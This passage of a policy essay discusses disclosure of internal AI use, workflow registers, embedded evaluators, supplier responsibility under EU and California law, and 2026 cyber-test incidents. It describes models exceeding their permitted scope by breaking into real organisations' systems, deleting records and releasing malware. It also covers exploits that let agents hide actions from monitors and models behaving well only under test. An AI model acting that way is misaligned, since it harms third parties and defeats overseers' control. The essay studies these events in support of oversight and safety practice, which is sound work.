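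The remedies protect trade secrets better than they protect developers from embarrassment. If an agent runs for days with no human review, a confidential report keeps that from the public, but the regulator may still object. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and argue that a developer benefits from finding the problem before it causes an incident. They also consider it fairly safe to describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but less safe to describe the particular classifiers that catch bad behaviour, because an attacker could study them.

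If a developer will disclose only four things, they would choose:

- the worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond;
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular standalone report to an extra section in the document that accompanies a new model, because that section might leave out work unrelated to the model. They want a report at least every 90 days and after any significant change in internal use.

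They considered asking for the total number of internal deployments but gave it a lower priority, which seems a mistake for a register. Without some total, a reader can't tell whether the uses a company describes are most of its sensitive work or a small, well-run part of it. A developer could publish the share of its computing that matches a current record, such as the 60% in the earlier invented example, without revealing any project.

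Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these disclosures, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written claim can be held against them later. That deterrent depends on somebody eventually discovering the deception, which is least likely for work that never leaves the company. As a partial remedy, they cite the access that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR to their most capable internal models for a risk report covering February and March 2026.

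### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group, is a template for internal-use risk reports that would suit California, New York and the EU. It covers two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or alters a model. Either could sabotage the developer's research, help with a catastrophic attack or copy the model's weights to somewhere the developer can't control.

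For each threat, the developer would report on means, motive and opportunity.

A model's means include its scores on research and hacking tests and its ability to reason without leaving a readable trace. Evidence of motive comes from reward hacking incidents and "honeypot" tests, in which the model appears to have an unmonitored chance to misbehave. Opportunity covers the model's uses, its permissions and how much of its code enters production without human review. It also covers how often the monitors catch known bad behaviour and raise false alarms.

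Insiders' means depend partly on how much more an internal model helps them than a public one does. Assessing their motive involves looking at staff vetting and past security violations, and assessing their opportunity involves counting how many people can use versions with the safety filters removed.

A developer should use this evidence to argue that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model is too weak to cause harm to fail as models improve. The argument that controls deny a model the opportunity to cause harm lasts longer if testers regularly attack those controls. They think safety will eventually depend most on the model's motives, which are hard to measure because a model might behave well only during tests.

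A register would help most with measuring opportunity. A developer with accurate records could count the workflows with write access to its training code and report how many had human review. Without a register, somebody would have to reconstruct these counts from access logs every quarter.

Delaney and colleagues recommend a report every three months, plus an update within 14 days if a change undermines the previous safety case. But a developer would first ask whether the system is riskier than anything it has released. Their examples of riskier systems are a more capable model, a model with fewer safeguards, and one trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Adding one tool would not normally make a system count as riskier.

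Suppose a developer gives write access to its training code to a checkpoint that is already on sale. Delaney and colleagues' definition of internal use includes released models with "expanded access", but their examples of riskier systems don't include such access, and the developer could describe the change as just adding one tool. Charnock and colleagues handle this case better because they would have the developer report any new use on privileged tasks, even if the developer thinks the previous safety case covers the risk.

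The guide also leaves out mistakes a model makes because a task is too hard for it. This keeps the reports focused on deliberate harm, but they would omit cases where an agent breaks a scorer by accident.

### A public summary and a confidential record

Charnock et al. and Delaney et al. propose similar arrangements, in which the public gets a summary and an auditor or regulator sees the details. Delaney et al. would put insider threats in a separate confidential annex, since an account of how a company vets and monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee. They also advise developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read what they publish.

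In the public summary of the invented record A, the developer might state that agents look for cheaper ways to train small models, under automated monitoring and without internet access. An auditor would see the whole record, the monitor's results and the list of restrictions that R-15 got around. The developer could also publish totals, such as how many high-risk workflows it had and how many requests its approvers refused.

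Cost is a weaker objection than it appears. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, though they give no estimate. The regulator's reading time is also manageable. If five developers each submitted 300 records every quarter, a regulator would receive 6,000 a year. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one full-time employee.

Reader-hours per year = 5 × 300 × 4 × ⅓ = 2,000

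It is hard to find a reader who can tell when a permission makes no sense. Delaney and colleagues warn that the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive. A few experts who chose their own sample of records and checked it against the job logs would probably learn more than a clerk who read all 6,000 records.

Leaks are a more serious worry. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the pilot it describes, which ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

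The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. An attacker could have used the details of either flaw, which is a good reason not to publish them straight away.

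In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions independently. A confidential level of disclosure protects the public only if someone outside the company can see the material and act on it, but here the full report went to the company under examination.

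### Proposals for more public disclosure

Some researchers want much more of this information in public. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out proposals from the Institute for Progress, a US policy institute. They want developers to disclose five kinds of information:

- the science behind general AI progress;
- how well AI can automate particular research tasks;
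- how far each company has automated its research;
- how it manages the risks, and what incidents it has had;
- the documents that describe how its models should behave.

They would leave the first three to voluntary disclosure. They think legal mandates should cover risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. They accept that some details should go only to the US government, but argue that leading companies in the United States and China already know most of the industry's general technical measurements. They note that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's architecture, data and training in 2020.

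The case for disclosure is strong for measurements that rivals could work out for themselves. It is weaker for the progress of automated research, the subject on which Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Voluntary figures, like those Anthropic and OpenAI published in September, are also hard to compare, and neither company has to adopt the other's measure.

Congress has related bills before it, including the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. As Fist and colleagues describe it, the bill would require developers to explain publicly how they review risk assessments before deploying a model internally. Developers would also send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This would extend something like California's approach nationwide, including its reliance on company-written summaries.

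### Who chooses what the auditor sees

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. An evaluator with that much access could check a workflow register properly by picking a record, asking its owner what the agents do and looking at the logs.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms.

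| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
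| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms show how much the details matter. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are.

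Access to people is more limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might well deter an engineer who wanted to mention an unregistered workflow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages can be useful evidence, as when Anthropic used its own to measure how much research Claude leads.

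Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the agreements, also concludes that they fall well short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why, after Altman's public commitment, the company was still haggling over small improvements in access.

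OpenAI told the US radio network NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Some limits are sensible in a first attempt, and Transluce may get information in early 2027 on how test results affect release decisions. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the most important gap for a register.

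The argument at Anthropic has been about independence. On 18 September the company appointed the consultancy Accenture to carry out embedded evaluation, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators who can watch models in training, follow decisions about how staff build and deploy them, and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. This is closer to auditing a register than any of OpenAI's four assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

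Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore seems to fail the condition on other business, even if its evaluators are honest.

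Anthropic acknowledges that funding is unsettled and says it should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. But people can dispute a group's independence even when the company doesn't pay it. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

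On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent external auditors. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they can publish.

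Government powers don't guarantee access either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta argues the company's lack of transparency hides the extent of its violations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations. If the law required developers to keep workflow records, an investigator would at least know which documents to ask for.

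## Who is responsible when compute, models or testing are bought in

An investigator who asks a developer for its workflow records may find that other companies hold part of the evidence. A developer can rent computers, build on another company's model, pay contractors for training data and have an outside laboratory test the result. If something goes wrong, each company can blame work that another one did.

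People disagree partly because they use "responsibility" to mean legal liability, the duty to approve, practical control or the duty to report. One company can have some of these without the others, and a contract can transfer only some of them.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Legal liability means having to pay compensation or a penalty after harm or a breach of the law. A contract can settle which company ultimately pays. For example, a cloud company may have promised to reimburse the developer if a fault in the cloud company's network lets an AI agent escape. Lawyers call this promise an indemnity. But a person whose data the agent stole never signed that contract and can generally still sue the developer, and a regulator can still fine the developer. The developer can also recover only as much as the cloud company can afford to pay.

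The duty to approve a workflow comes mostly from the developer's own rules. A developer could hire somebody else to decide, but a supplier that earns money from the run is a poor choice because it has a stake in the decision and knows nothing about the developer's other workflows. Contracts are more useful for adding a second approval. For example, a clause can let a model's original maker refuse a proposed use.

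Practical control is the ability to see, change or stop the work. It depends on passwords, network settings and who holds the weights, so a contract gives a party control only if that party also receives the access it needs. For example, a contractual right to stop a test at any hour cannot be used overnight if the only person with the password works for the tester and is unavailable.

The duty to report an incident falls on whoever the law names. A contract can require a supplier to tell the developer about an incident within hours, which the developer may need to meet its own deadline. The developer can also pay someone else to write and send the report, but if the report never arrives, it is still the developer that has broken the law.

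### What developers buy

| What the developer buys | What the supplier controls | What the developer may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Buildings, chips and the network between machines | Which of the supplier's staff have administrator access |
| Another company's model as a research tool | The weights, safeguards and updates | Whether the model changed overnight |
| Another company's model as a base for post-training | The original training | Faults and data from that training |
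| A managed training service | The training software, and often the weights | How the service applies the developer's settings |
| Data and human feedback | The people who write or grade answers | Whether those people used an AI model to do it |
| Outside testing | The test tasks and often the sandbox | Whether the sandbox is sealed |

A register is most likely to miss the research tool, because an engineer can connect another company's coding agent to the training code with a subscription that looks like ordinary office software. The model field is also harder to fill in. The imaginary developer in the earlier example could tie its record to R-14 because it held R-14's weights. If a supplier hosts the model, the developer can record only the version name the supplier gives, and must trust the supplier not to change the model behind that name.

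A managed training service provides more than rented compute. The customer uploads data and chooses settings, and the supplier's software does the training. This can be safer than a small company's own attempt, but the job would bypass a launch check on the customer's scheduler.

When a developer buys data, it also gets any faults in that data. In record B, the invented post-training workflow, an outside vendor supplied 600 of the 1,800 RL environments. If a tenth of the vendor's environments are flawed, that is 60 flawed environments. Anthropic could ask its own staff to repair the environments they had built, but whoever built a bought environment works for the vendor and may have moved on to another customer.

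### Whether suppliers should share the burden

The simplest position is that the developer stays responsible for everything, because it chose to do the work and chose who would help. Only the developer knows what the whole workflow is for. The cloud company sees a job running on several thousand chips, and the data vendor sees an order for programming tasks, so neither can judge whether the finished model will be dangerous. If responsibility passed to whoever did the work, a developer would also have an incentive to send its riskiest tests to a small laboratory that could never pay for an accident.

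If the developer is responsible for what it buys in, it has to answer for things it cannot inspect. A start-up that rents computers from one of the world's largest companies can't demand to examine the data centre. It can refuse to buy, but if every supplier offers similar terms, refusing means giving up the work.

Cloud contracts usually make each party responsible for securing what it controls. The cloud company secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer secures its own accounts, data and settings. This gives each duty to the party that can fix the fault. For example, only the customer knows whether it meant to leave a connection open.

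The developer still has to check when duties are divided. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, covers companies that develop and train models and treats them as one layer of a larger "AI stack". Under the guidelines, auditors should confirm that an independent assessment covers the training environments and data pipelines, and should read the contracts with outside data providers. They should also compare the company's inventory of models with its training job logs, much as the invented developer compared its register with a month of jobs.

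Control is hardest to assign where two companies' work meets. Suppose a tester builds a sandbox on rented computers. The cloud company supplies the network controls, the tester sets them, and the developer tells the model that it is offline. If a connection is left open, each company may believe another checked it. A developer could also deliberately limit its control, for instance by buying a managed service, and then argue that it has few duties.

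Others would give suppliers their own duties to check customers and refuse dangerous work. The best argument for this is that suppliers see activity across many customers. A cloud company might notice someone using the same stolen password to start jobs in three customers' accounts. A model vendor might see attempts from dozens of accounts to remove its model's safeguards in the same way. A tester who finds a hole in one developer's sandbox can warn other developers that use the same software.

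Many US banks depend on core providers, companies that run their main account-processing systems. According to Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, regulators proposed in September to supervise these companies more closely, because they sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them. A bank with a duty to examine its supplier can't do so without the supplier's cooperation.

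A cloud company acting as gatekeeper for AI would have a harder task. To judge whether a training run was dangerous, it would have to read the customer's code and data, even though several large cloud companies develop models that compete with their customers' models. The company would also lose revenue whenever it refused a job. Its duty would probably have to be limited to checking what it already sees, such as the customer's identity, the size of a job and the traffic leaving the network.

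The positions conflict less when each applies to a different kind of responsibility. The developer should keep the duty to approve, since only it knows what the work is for. Control is the better guide to who should run each safeguard. Suppliers have a wider view, so they should have to warn of problems, but that view doesn't justify letting them approve the work. Liability and reporting depend on the law.

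### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company that puts a model on the market under its own brand is the provider, whether it developed the model itself or had the model developed for it. A company therefore can't avoid being the provider by hiring somebody else to do the training. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says this wording needs careful interpretation. A customer that specified the data and approved each stage clearly had a model developed, but this is less clear for a customer that put its name on a model the supplier had mostly finished.

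Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that commissions a model from another company and places it on the market is the model's provider. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The Commission also treats later training by or on behalf of the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a contractor that does the post-training for the provider doesn't become the provider of a new model.

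An independent company that modifies somebody else's model is in a different position. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified version, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, warns that it is not always clear who must comply. In the Commission's view, the modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission compares the computing power used for training:

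Modifier's training compute > one third of the original model's training compute

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed number instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used in laws to measure training.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently make the modifier a provider, and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

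Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a change to a model is. Anthropic made an Opus-class model far more prone to attack other systems by training it on 80 flawed environments, which probably took much less than a third of the original compute. The wording about systemic risk could still cover such a change. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and a company that read only the FAQ might not check the wording about systemic risk.

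The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it does not appear to have ruled on the one-third test or on what it means to have a model developed. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026 and shows no replacement for these.

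Responsibility is even less certain if a company keeps the modified model for itself, because the definition of a model's provider depends on placing the model on the market. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Nobody has settled whether training a future product counts as such a process.

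### Who counts as a frontier developer in California

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition refers to computing power the developer has used or intends to use and doesn't mention who owns the machines, so renting them should make no difference. The word "initiated" probably covers a company that pays a managed service to train its model. The service has arguably also "trained" the model, in which case both companies could be frontier developers.

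The law is harder to apply to a company that builds on another company's model. The computing power counted includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On one reading, a company that adds a little training to a model already above 10²⁶ has trained a frontier model. But the definition also refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the company must have done that much training itself. No court appears to have decided between these readings.

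SB 53 doesn't treat giving a third party access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to a tester without publishing the report required at launch. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the frontier developer is responsible for reporting incidents. A cloud company or tester may still file a report, because the state's reporting system is open to the public.

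The legislature also found that collective safety depends in part on frontier developers "taking due care in their development and deployment" of models. This finding supports the view that responsibility stays with whoever chose to do the work, but it is a statement of intent and creates no duty by itself.

### How banks answer for outsourced work

US bank regulators are stricter about suppliers. Their 2023 guidance on third parties remains in effect until they adopt a replacement, according to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Mondaq's *Crystal Clear*, a law firm's summary of a companion guide for small banks, says a bank must ensure that outsourced operations are safe and lawful "just as if the bank were performing the activities itself". The summary estimates that about one in four recent public enforcement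 actions against banks mentioned poor management of suppliers, so regulators had been enforcing this principle.

In September 2026, regulators proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on how banks manage third-party risk, having concluded that banks and examiners were using it as a checklist. The proposal mainly relaxes how closely a bank must watch its suppliers. A bank would first assess the risk of each relationship, then give heightened oversight only where serious harm was materially likely. Examiners would defer to a bank's reasonable judgement. Banks would still be ultimately liable for what suppliers do in regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

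Subcontractors would also get less direct attention, because a bank would normally oversee them through its main supplier and that supplier's own checks. An AI developer that copied this rule might never learn that its data vendor had subcontracted the grading of answers, or that the subcontractor's staff used an AI model to do it. For high-risk workflows, the record should name any subcontractor with access to the weights, the data or the scorers.

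*Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the proposed guidance is non-binding and open for public comment until 16 December. Bank examiners can follow up when a bank manages a supplier poorly. No regulator has comparable powers to routinely inspect an AI developer's suppliers.

### Four companies and one training run

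In this hypothetical case, company A has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells company B a copy of the weights and a licence to modify them. B turns the model into a programming agent, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations on machines it rents from company C. B then asks company D, a testing laboratory, to test how well the agent can attack computers. B uses C's machines to run a version of the agent with refusals turned off, and D connects to it from its own sandbox.

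B's share of A's training compute = (2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3 × 10²⁶) ≈ 6.7%

This is far below a third, so on the EU's indicative test A remains the provider of the model, and B is at most the provider of an AI system built on it. If A keeps its training compute secret and B cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. B has used six times that amount, so it would count as the provider of a model with systemic risk, although the weights and the training run are the same. B should therefore ask A for its training compute before signing the licence.

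Who counts as the provider also depends on the purpose of the deal. If A had hired B to do the same post-training for A's own product, A would be the provider no matter how much compute B used.

In California, A is a frontier developer however the law is read. B's own training compute is a fifth of the threshold, but A's and B's combined is more than three times it, so B's status depends on whether A's training counts toward B's total, which no court has decided. Even if B is a frontier developer, it has to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of internal-use risk only if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

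| Record field or duty | Who has the facts or the power | What B needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, purpose, approver, risk rating, expiry | B | Known hazards of the base model, from A |
| Model and checkpoint | A for the base model; B for later checkpoints | The fingerprint of the weights that A delivered |
| Permissions | B for the job; C for its administrators; D inside its sandbox | Lists of accounts and open connections |
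| Datasets | A for the original training; B for post-training | A summary of A's data, to check it for test questions |
| Safeguards | B for refusals and monitoring; C for separation between customers; D for the sandbox | Evidence that each one is working |
| Outside suppliers | B for A, C and D; each of them for its subcontractors | Names of subcontractors with access |
| Stopping the training run | B by cancelling the job; C by suspending B's account | A contact at C who answers at any hour |
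| Stopping a test | D by ending it; B by switching off the model | A contact at D who answers at any hour |
| Reporting a serious incident in the EU | A as provider; B if it becomes one | Prompt notice from C and D |
| Reporting a critical safety incident in California | A for its models; B if it is a frontier developer | Prompt notice from C and D |

B has to be responsible for its whole record, even though it knows only enough to fill in part of it, because A, C and D each see only a fragment and none of them knows why B is running the test.

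Suppose D's monitor notices at 2 a.m. that the agent is probing a machine outside the sandbox. D can end the test and B can switch off the model. C could suspend B's account but would probably hesitate, because that would also stop all of B's other work. A can do very little that night, because B has its own copy of the weights and ending the licence would involve lawyers. If A had kept the weights and let B fine-tune the model through an online service, A could have cut off access immediately. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may also be an important factor in deciding who modified a model.

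In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If contractor D takes ten days to tell developer B, the state could hear about the incident 25 days after it happened. If the contract requires D to tell B within one day, the longest delay falls to 16 days. If a court held that B had discovered the incident when D did, B might also miss the deadline without knowing it.

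Perhaps nobody would have to report the incident. If B is not a frontier developer, the state would have to rely on A to report, and A's duty covers incidents involving "its frontier models". A could argue that the version B modified is no longer one of its models. The incident must also be serious enough to qualify. An agent that broke into another company's server but injured nobody might not meet that threshold, unless it had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

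OpenAI has procedures for incidents that outsiders discover, and its staff decide whether the law requires a report. Its framework gives end users, regulators and the press as examples of possible sources. The examples don't include suppliers or testers, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

### What the contract should provide

B needs the suppliers' logs to check its own record. C's logs should show which jobs ran, which accounts started them, what connections they opened and when C's own administrators had access. D's logs should include the model's commands and the network traffic. Every log entry should include the identifier of B's record.

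Configuration checks should produce evidence shortly before each run. Suppliers often offer an auditor's report on their general security, and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines list several kinds. These reports cover a past period, so they can't show that the sandbox is sealed for the coming run. A failed test connection shortly before the run can show this.

A supplier should have to give notice as soon as it suspects an incident, because confirmation can take weeks. It should have to report near-misses too, and all reports should go to a named person at B. A should also have to warn B about faults it discovers in the base model after the sale. Otherwise A might fix a serious fault in its own product while B keeps training on the old weights.

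Audit rights let B check what a supplier has told it, but C has thousands of customers and won't let each of them inspect its buildings. Customers could instead share one independent inspection. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) notes in its summary that the bank proposal also covers such joint arrangements.

The right to stop work needs the most careful wording. The supplier should stop as soon as an authorised person asks, and argue about the cost afterwards. C and D should also be free to stop on their own judgement without breaching the contract, provided they act in good faith. The parties should practise a stop at least once outside working hours. They also need to agree what happens after a stop, including who deletes the remaining copies of the weights and who keeps the logs.

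A small company may get few of these terms from a large supplier, but it can rely on the supplier less. B can block outgoing connections in its own settings on C's machines, and it can let D use the model remotely without sending the weights. B should record any remaining risk and the approver's reasons for accepting it. The bank proposal likewise lets a bank accept some remaining risk when reducing it is impractical or the bank has few alternatives.

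### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

Anthropic has published unusually specific requirements for outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. After incidents during external tests in the summer of 2026, it asked every such organisation to commit to a list of practices. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, and it resumed external cyber tests once the practices were in place.

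It gives two reasons for singling out this work. The testers have versions of the model without the filters that normally block tasks such as writing malware. Cyber tests also reward a model for persisting and finding ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour becomes likely. If a model left its permitted scope in one run out of 1,000, and the runs were independent, 5,000 runs would almost certainly include at least one such case.

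Chance of at least one case = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

By default, a test should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys to that service should stay outside the sandbox. Someone must check this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its scope.

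Before the real test, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report it. The tester should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model facing a broken or impossible task often looks for another way to finish it and may try targets nobody meant to include.

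Each prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access, because that claim can turn out to be false. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

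During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should stop the test and alert a person.

These practices apply in full when testers use their own sandboxes, agents or testing software for cyber work. They don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic was preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

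The list is strong on configuration checks and on stopping a test, and its instructions on scope would fit easily into the purpose and permissions fields of a record. It is weaker on arrangements between the companies. The monitor must alert a person, but the list sets no deadline for the tester to inform Anthropic. It also doesn't cover how long testers keep their logs, whether Anthropic may inspect a sandbox, or who at each company is responsible for the test. Anthropic says it asked testers to "commit", but doesn't explain whether the commitments are contractual or what happens to a tester that breaks them.

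Anthropic has some practical control when testers reach the model through its own service. It can cut off a tester's access to prevent further model output, but commands the model has already started in the tester's sandbox may keep running. Anthropic may also have limited bargaining power over some testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, because a developer would find it hard to demand the right to audit a government body.

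## What the incidents of 2026 show about missing owners and records

Anthropic wrote its rules for outside testers after its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during another test the same summer. Both incidents depended on facts that a workflow record is supposed to contain, such as whether a model could reach the internet and whether anyone was monitoring it.

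One can judge how much a register would have helped in each case by asking what the workflow was, who ran it, and which permission or safeguard differed from what people believed. One can then ask whether a correct record would have shown the difference and whether anyone would have acted on it. The companies' own accounts cover much of the factual part, but whether a record would have helped has to be inferred, because outsiders don't know what records the companies kept.

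The public accounts are weak evidence about whether owners were missing. Neither Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nor OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the person responsible for the test. But Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviewers look for faults in the system instead of blaming individuals. Such a company would leave names out even if every workflow had an owner.

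### The open connection in Irregular's tests

Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers and helps run them. Its tests for Anthropic were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on another machine in a fictional setting. Anthropic ran them without the usual cyber safeguards.

Anthropic's prompt had ruled out internet access, but it was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew it was open. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of those runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and affected the same organisation, where the model downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems, then concluded that the target was real and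 stopped.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and had found all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

A register would probably not have prevented this by itself. The owner would have written "no internet access" in the permissions field and the approver would have agreed, both mistakenly believing it was true. The entry might have made the fault harder to notice, because later readers would have taken a signed record as proof. The register would have helped only if it required evidence, such as the time of a failed test connection and the name of the person who tried it. Anthropic says carefully validating every internet path before the tests and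 monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Asking for that name would also have required the two companies to decide who was responsible for the check. Anthropic has since said it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The company would almost certainly have acted on a correct entry, because it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access.

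Anthropic's spring security effort had missed, "above all", third-party evaluations. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs it later searched, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six relevant runs.

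Chance of including at least one = 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

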